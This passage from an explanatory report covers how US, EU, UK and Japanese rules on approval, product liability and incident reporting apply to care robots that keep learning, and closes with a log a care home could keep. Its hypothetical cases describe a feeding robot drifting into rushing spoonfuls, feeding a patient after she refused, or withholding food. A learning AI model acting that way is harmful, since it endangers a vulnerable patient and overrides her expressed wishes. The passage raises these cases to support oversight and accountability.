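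Continuous learning from one patient therefore fits such a plan if the robot adjusts a few settings within a tested range. If the robot rewrites its own model of how she swallows, the plan is a poor fit, because nobody could test each new version before it fed her. Adjustments within a range may not need a plan if the FDA reviewed that range as part of the original robot. None of the six hypothetical examples in the guidance involves a device that keeps learning from one patient. In the closest example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for particular hospitals and then tests the result.

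The plan also limits what the maker can add later. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of skin-lesion software needs a new application to use a thermal camera that the plan didn't mention. The feeding robot's maker would probably need one too if the robot began reading the patient's face through a new camera. Extending the robot to people with dementia would also need a new application if they weren't among its intended users. If a planned change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

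The guidance recommends telling users about changes, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the patient first. The plan in the table would also let the robot shorten the wait even if she then refused more spoonfuls, because it tests only for early arrivals. A careful maker could add a second test to check that refusals don't rise.

### Home robots that aren't medical devices

A companion robot without a medical purpose is an ordinary consumer product in many respects, and no public body has to approve it before sale. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and companies must tell it about defects that could create a substantial hazard. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives customers about what the robot does or what happens to their data.

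The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, fills gaps that more specific laws leave. Makers must consider a product's ability to learn, where relevant, and the risks to vulnerable users such as older and disabled people. National market surveillance authorities enforce the regulation, but they usually learn of a problem only after somebody complains or gets hurt.

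### The United Kingdom and Japan

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices under regulations from 2002. In 2023 it joined the American and Canadian regulators in publishing principles for predetermined change control plans. Britain's machinery rules date from 2008 and follow the older EU directive, which does not specifically cover self-evolving behaviour. The Office for Product Safety and Standards oversees consumer products, and in England the Care Quality Commission inspects care homes. Northern Ireland largely follows the EU's product rules.

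Japan acted earlier. Since 2020, it has let makers of medical devices get approval for a plan of future improvements, then notify the regulator before making each one. Consumer product law covers many care robots that have no medical purpose, and requires their makers to report serious accidents to the Consumer Affairs Agency.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose a feeding robot learns to bring the spoon sooner, and the patient chokes. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, she can claim compensation from the maker without proving that it was careless, but she has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect harmed her.

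The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software under the maker's control, even if the product learnt the harmful behaviour after it was sold. In most countries, though, a maker may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available.

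Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when a case is too technical for the patient to prove in full. These powers are important for a learning robot because the version that hurt the patient may no longer exist. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover the indignity of being fed a spoonful she had refused, so any claim for that would have to rest on national law.

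Other people may also be liable, usually because they were careless:

- **The care home** may have to pay if staff ignored her coughing, or left the old settings in place after a stroke.
- **A professional** who set an unsafe lower limit would answer for it if a competent colleague would have chosen differently.
- **A family member** who shortened the wait to finish lunch sooner might be liable too. But the maker should have foreseen this and kept the available settings safe.

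The daughter's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable maker owes the patient, though the maker may try to recover some of the money from her. Anyone who substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control, for example by replacing its safety software, can become liable as a manufacturer. Choosing from the on-screen settings shouldn't make someone liable in this way.

Britain still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which has no special rule for products that keep learning. In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law, so the answer may vary by state.

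### Why incident records may miss the harm

The FDA publishes reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries, while patients and families can report voluntarily. Britain's Yellow Card scheme also takes reports from the public. These systems work well for sudden, obvious failures, such as a robot's arm falling on someone.

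Harm from adaptation may look different. Suppose a robot learns to stop offering food whenever a patient pauses, and she loses 4 kg in six months. Her doctor may blame her dementia, and her family may never connect the weight loss with the robot. No part has broken, and the software has worked as designed. Anyone who does file a report may write "weight loss" or "not eating" and never mention learning. Finding no harm from adaptation in MAUDE would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

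Such reports could also cover only a few robots, since most robots in long-term studies didn't keep learning about the person between sessions. The home trials of feeding robots kept careful records but lasted only days, so they can't show how a robot would affect a patient's eating over a year.

Some reporting rules could help reveal harm that develops more slowly. Medical device makers in the EU must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Such a report might reveal that a group of robots had all learnt to rush feeding, provided someone had recorded when patients coughed. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, reportable incidents will also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Feeding a patient who has refused might conceivably qualify, but courts have yet to consider the question.

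### What a care home should log

The robot's own records can't be enough, because if the robot has misread a patient, its records will contain the same mistake. A care home needs to compare those records with evidence from other sources.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The settings the patient first agreed to, and the date and cause of every change | How far the robot has drifted, and whether a person or the software moved it |
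| Each refusal, and what the robot did next | A robot that keeps trying after she has said no |
| Her weight, leftovers, coughing and length of meals | Harm that the robot doesn't measure |
| Changes in her illness, medicines, teeth and carers | Other explanations |
| Software updates | A change that affected several patients at once |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because a robot may take longer than that to drift. The home should keep the original settings for as long as the patient uses the robot. It should record events rather than continuous video, because the records are sensitive data and the aides appear in them too.

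Someone who knows the patient should review the log each month. If it looks worrying, staff could return the robot to its original settings for a while and see whether she does better. A few days may not be enough to tell. If she had been coughing at one meal in five, there would be about a 27% chance of her coughing at no more than one of the next 12 meals even if the settings made no difference. Staff needn't wait for statistical proof before restoring a slower spoon, but they would need to observe more meals to know whether the faster one caused the coughing.

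A single home may also have too few robots to see a pattern. If adaptation harms one patient in 50, a home with six robots has about an 11% chance of having at least one such patient. A maker with 5,000 robots would have about 100 such patients, but it can't find them unless care homes report the coughing and weight loss. Homes should therefore insist on a purchase contract that gives them access to their own logs and requires the maker to warn every home when reports from several homes point to the same problem.
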